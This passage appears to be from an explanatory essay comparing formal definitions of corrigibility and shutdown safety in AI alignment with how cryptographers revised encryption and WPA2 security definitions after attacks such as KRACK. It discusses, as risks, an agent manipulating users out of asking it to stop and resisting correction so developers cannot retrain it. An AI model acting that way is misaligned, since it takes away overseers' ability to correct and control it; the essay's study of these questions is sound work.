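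Designers could instead require that everything an attacker can observe, taken together, has no mutual information with the secret. To check this, they would need a complete list of what an attacker can observe, and a defender of Wentworth's argument conceded that they might overlook something like the device's vibrations. True names therefore protect against clever use of the channels that designers know about, but don't identify which channels exist.

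Another participant questioned whether alignment needs this level of protection. The equipment has to withstand a hostile attacker, while alignment aims for an AI system that tries to keep its own behaviour on course. Such a system wouldn't look for every flaw in its definition. Wentworth acknowledges that markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. He thinks people might also find a solution to alignment by accident, but that without a theory they wouldn't know which parts of the solution mattered.

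### Whether corrigibility has a robust definition

In a 2026 post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes doubts that corrigibility has a useful true name, because of a difficulty with manipulation. People change each other's goals all the time, and call it advice when they approve and manipulation when they don't. He argues that the intuition behind this distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's choices start with that person and have no earlier causes. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone presses it, people trace the press back to Bob's will. The better an AI system can predict how its words will affect someone's desires, the less useful this distinction is to it.

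Byrnes goes through a number of attempts to define the difference:

- The designers could compare what a person wants with what they would want if the AI had done nothing. But telling someone a plain fact can change what they want.
- The AI could be indifferent to what people end up believing or wanting. It would then be bad at explaining anything difficult, because a good teacher tries to change what the student believes.
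- An impact penalty can't separate good advice from manipulation, because both can have large effects on a person's goals.

One reply, apparently by Wentworth, argues that a robust notion should exist. A general intelligence solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones. If the part that worked on one subproblem could take over the other parts for its own purposes, the system would stop working. Any system that can reason generally must therefore have some way to keep its parts from manipulating each other, and this might be the notion that alignment needs. The reply concedes that the argument doesn't identify the notion.

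Byrnes answers that people keep their wider goal in mind while they work on part of it, and learn from the times when they lose sight of it. He sees no new lesson for AI here. His reply may be right about the parts of a single mind, which serve a common goal. But a rule that keeps those parts from interfering with each other might not protect people outside the system, whose goals can differ from the system's.

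This doubt affects some criteria more than others. Designers can test whether an agent obeys an explicit request without defining manipulation. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition also doesn't mention manipulation, but it depends on the user's own utility function. If an agent can change what the user wants, someone still has to decide which version of the user's values counts.

### How cryptographers revised their definitions

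Cryptographers have also met formal definitions and then found them inadequate. They commonly define secure encryption by a game in which an attacker picks two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and guesses which it is. The encryption counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. In *chosen-plaintext* security, the attacker may have other messages encrypted while playing. In *chosen-ciphertext* security, the attacker may also have encrypted messages decrypted, except the one they are trying to identify.

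A cipher can meet the chosen-plaintext definition and still fail badly in use. Suppose it encrypts each message with a fresh, unpredictable string of bits called a pad, flipping each message bit where the pad has a 1. With the pad 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100. An attacker who sees 1100 can change the last bit and ask for the decryption of 1101, which is 1011. Changing the last bit back gives the original message, 1010.

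Real systems can reveal enough through their behaviour for an attacker to decrypt messages, even though they don't usually decrypt messages on request. In 1998, the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher used servers' error messages to attack the encryption that secure websites relied on. Researchers had already defined chosen-ciphertext security, and the attack gave designers a practical reason to require it.

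The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 failed in a different way. A device joining a network and its access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005. As Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, summarises the position, there was a proof that the key stays secret and another that the encryption protocol is secure. Yet Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, a paper from the same year, showed how to attack the handshake. Their method works as follows:

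1. The device receives the third handshake message, installs the key and sets a counter to 0. It encrypts each message with the key and the next number from the counter.
2. An attacker positioned between the device and the access point blocks the device's confirmation.
3. The access point assumes that its message got lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key again and resets the counter to 0.

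The device now uses the same numbers with the same key as before, so it is using the same pad twice. Encrypting 1010 and 0011 with the pad 0110 gives 1100 and 0101. These differ in their first and last bits, so the original messages do too, and an attacker who knows that one is 1010 can work out that the other is 0011.

The attacker never learns the key, so the proof that it stays secret is still valid. But the proof's definition of security did not cover how often the device installs the key. The encryption assumes that the device never uses the same number twice with one key, and this omission allowed that assumption to fail.

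Repairing the protocol took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to bypass both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, built a model that included repeated messages, power-saving features and the consequences of reusing a number. Without countermeasures, the model reproduced the known attacks. They proved that, with certain countermeasures, the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates the two parties.

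### What alignment research lacks

Several conditions helped cryptographers make these revisions. They agree on what counts as a successful attack, because an attacker who can read other people's messages has clearly succeeded. Outsiders can try to break a system and publish the result, and manufacturers can then update the system. Cremers and colleagues also had a written standard to model, and they could check the model against known attacks before using it to prove anything about the repairs.

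Alignment researchers share some of these advantages. They can test a definition on paper with almost no resources. Soares and colleagues published the coin example in the same paper as the theorem it undermines. Developers can also retrain current models after a visible failure.

For more capable systems, three of the conditions are in doubt:

- **Agreement on what counts as a failure.** Researchers can easily tell whether a system ignored a request to stop. They have no comparable test for whether it manipulated someone out of making the request.
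- **The ability to repair a system after it fails.** Someone who attacks a Wi-Fi network can't normally stop the manufacturer from issuing an update. An agent that resists correction may be able to stop its developers from retraining it.
- **A specification of the system.** The Wi-Fi standard runs to more than 3,000 pages and is hard to analyse, but it does state what a device should do. Nobody has an equivalent document for what a trained neural network will do, so a proof about an idealised agent may not apply to it.

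The lack of repair is especially serious for shutdown, because a flaw in an AI system's shutdown behaviour can remove the control people would need to fix it. A wireless device with a flawed handshake remains under its owner's control.

### What a refuted definition leaves behind

A counterexample to a definition usually doesn't invalidate the theorems proved about it. Key secrecy is still worth having in a Wi-Fi handshake, and Cremers and colleagues proved it again in their more detailed analysis. Utility indifference also still has the properties that Soares and colleagues proved, so Carey and Everitt could work out which further assumptions would make it safe, and a designer can check those assumptions.

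A refuted definition can also become part of a better one. Designers often get chosen-ciphertext security by taking a cipher with only chosen-plaintext security and adding a code that exposes any tampering. Similarly, one of Soares and colleagues' five desiderata, that an agent shut down when told to, became one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions.

The counterexample can be used to test later proposals. Causal indifference passes the coin test that utility indifference fails, but an agent that satisfies Thornley's POST and his further conditions can still fail the test. A proposal that passes may have other flaws, but its designers can check for this one before the system is used.

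Finally, a proof makes a surprising failure easier to trace. Wentworth points out that a proof rules out many unforeseen problems at once if its assumptions hold. If a system does something the proof excluded, either the proof contains an error or one of its assumptions is false. If the system does harm that the proof never excluded, as the Wi-Fi handshake did, the definition is incomplete. The handshake was 14 years old and most protected Wi-Fi networks depended on it when Vanhoef and Piessens published their attack, but researchers found the flaws in utility indifference before anyone had built a system that relied on it.
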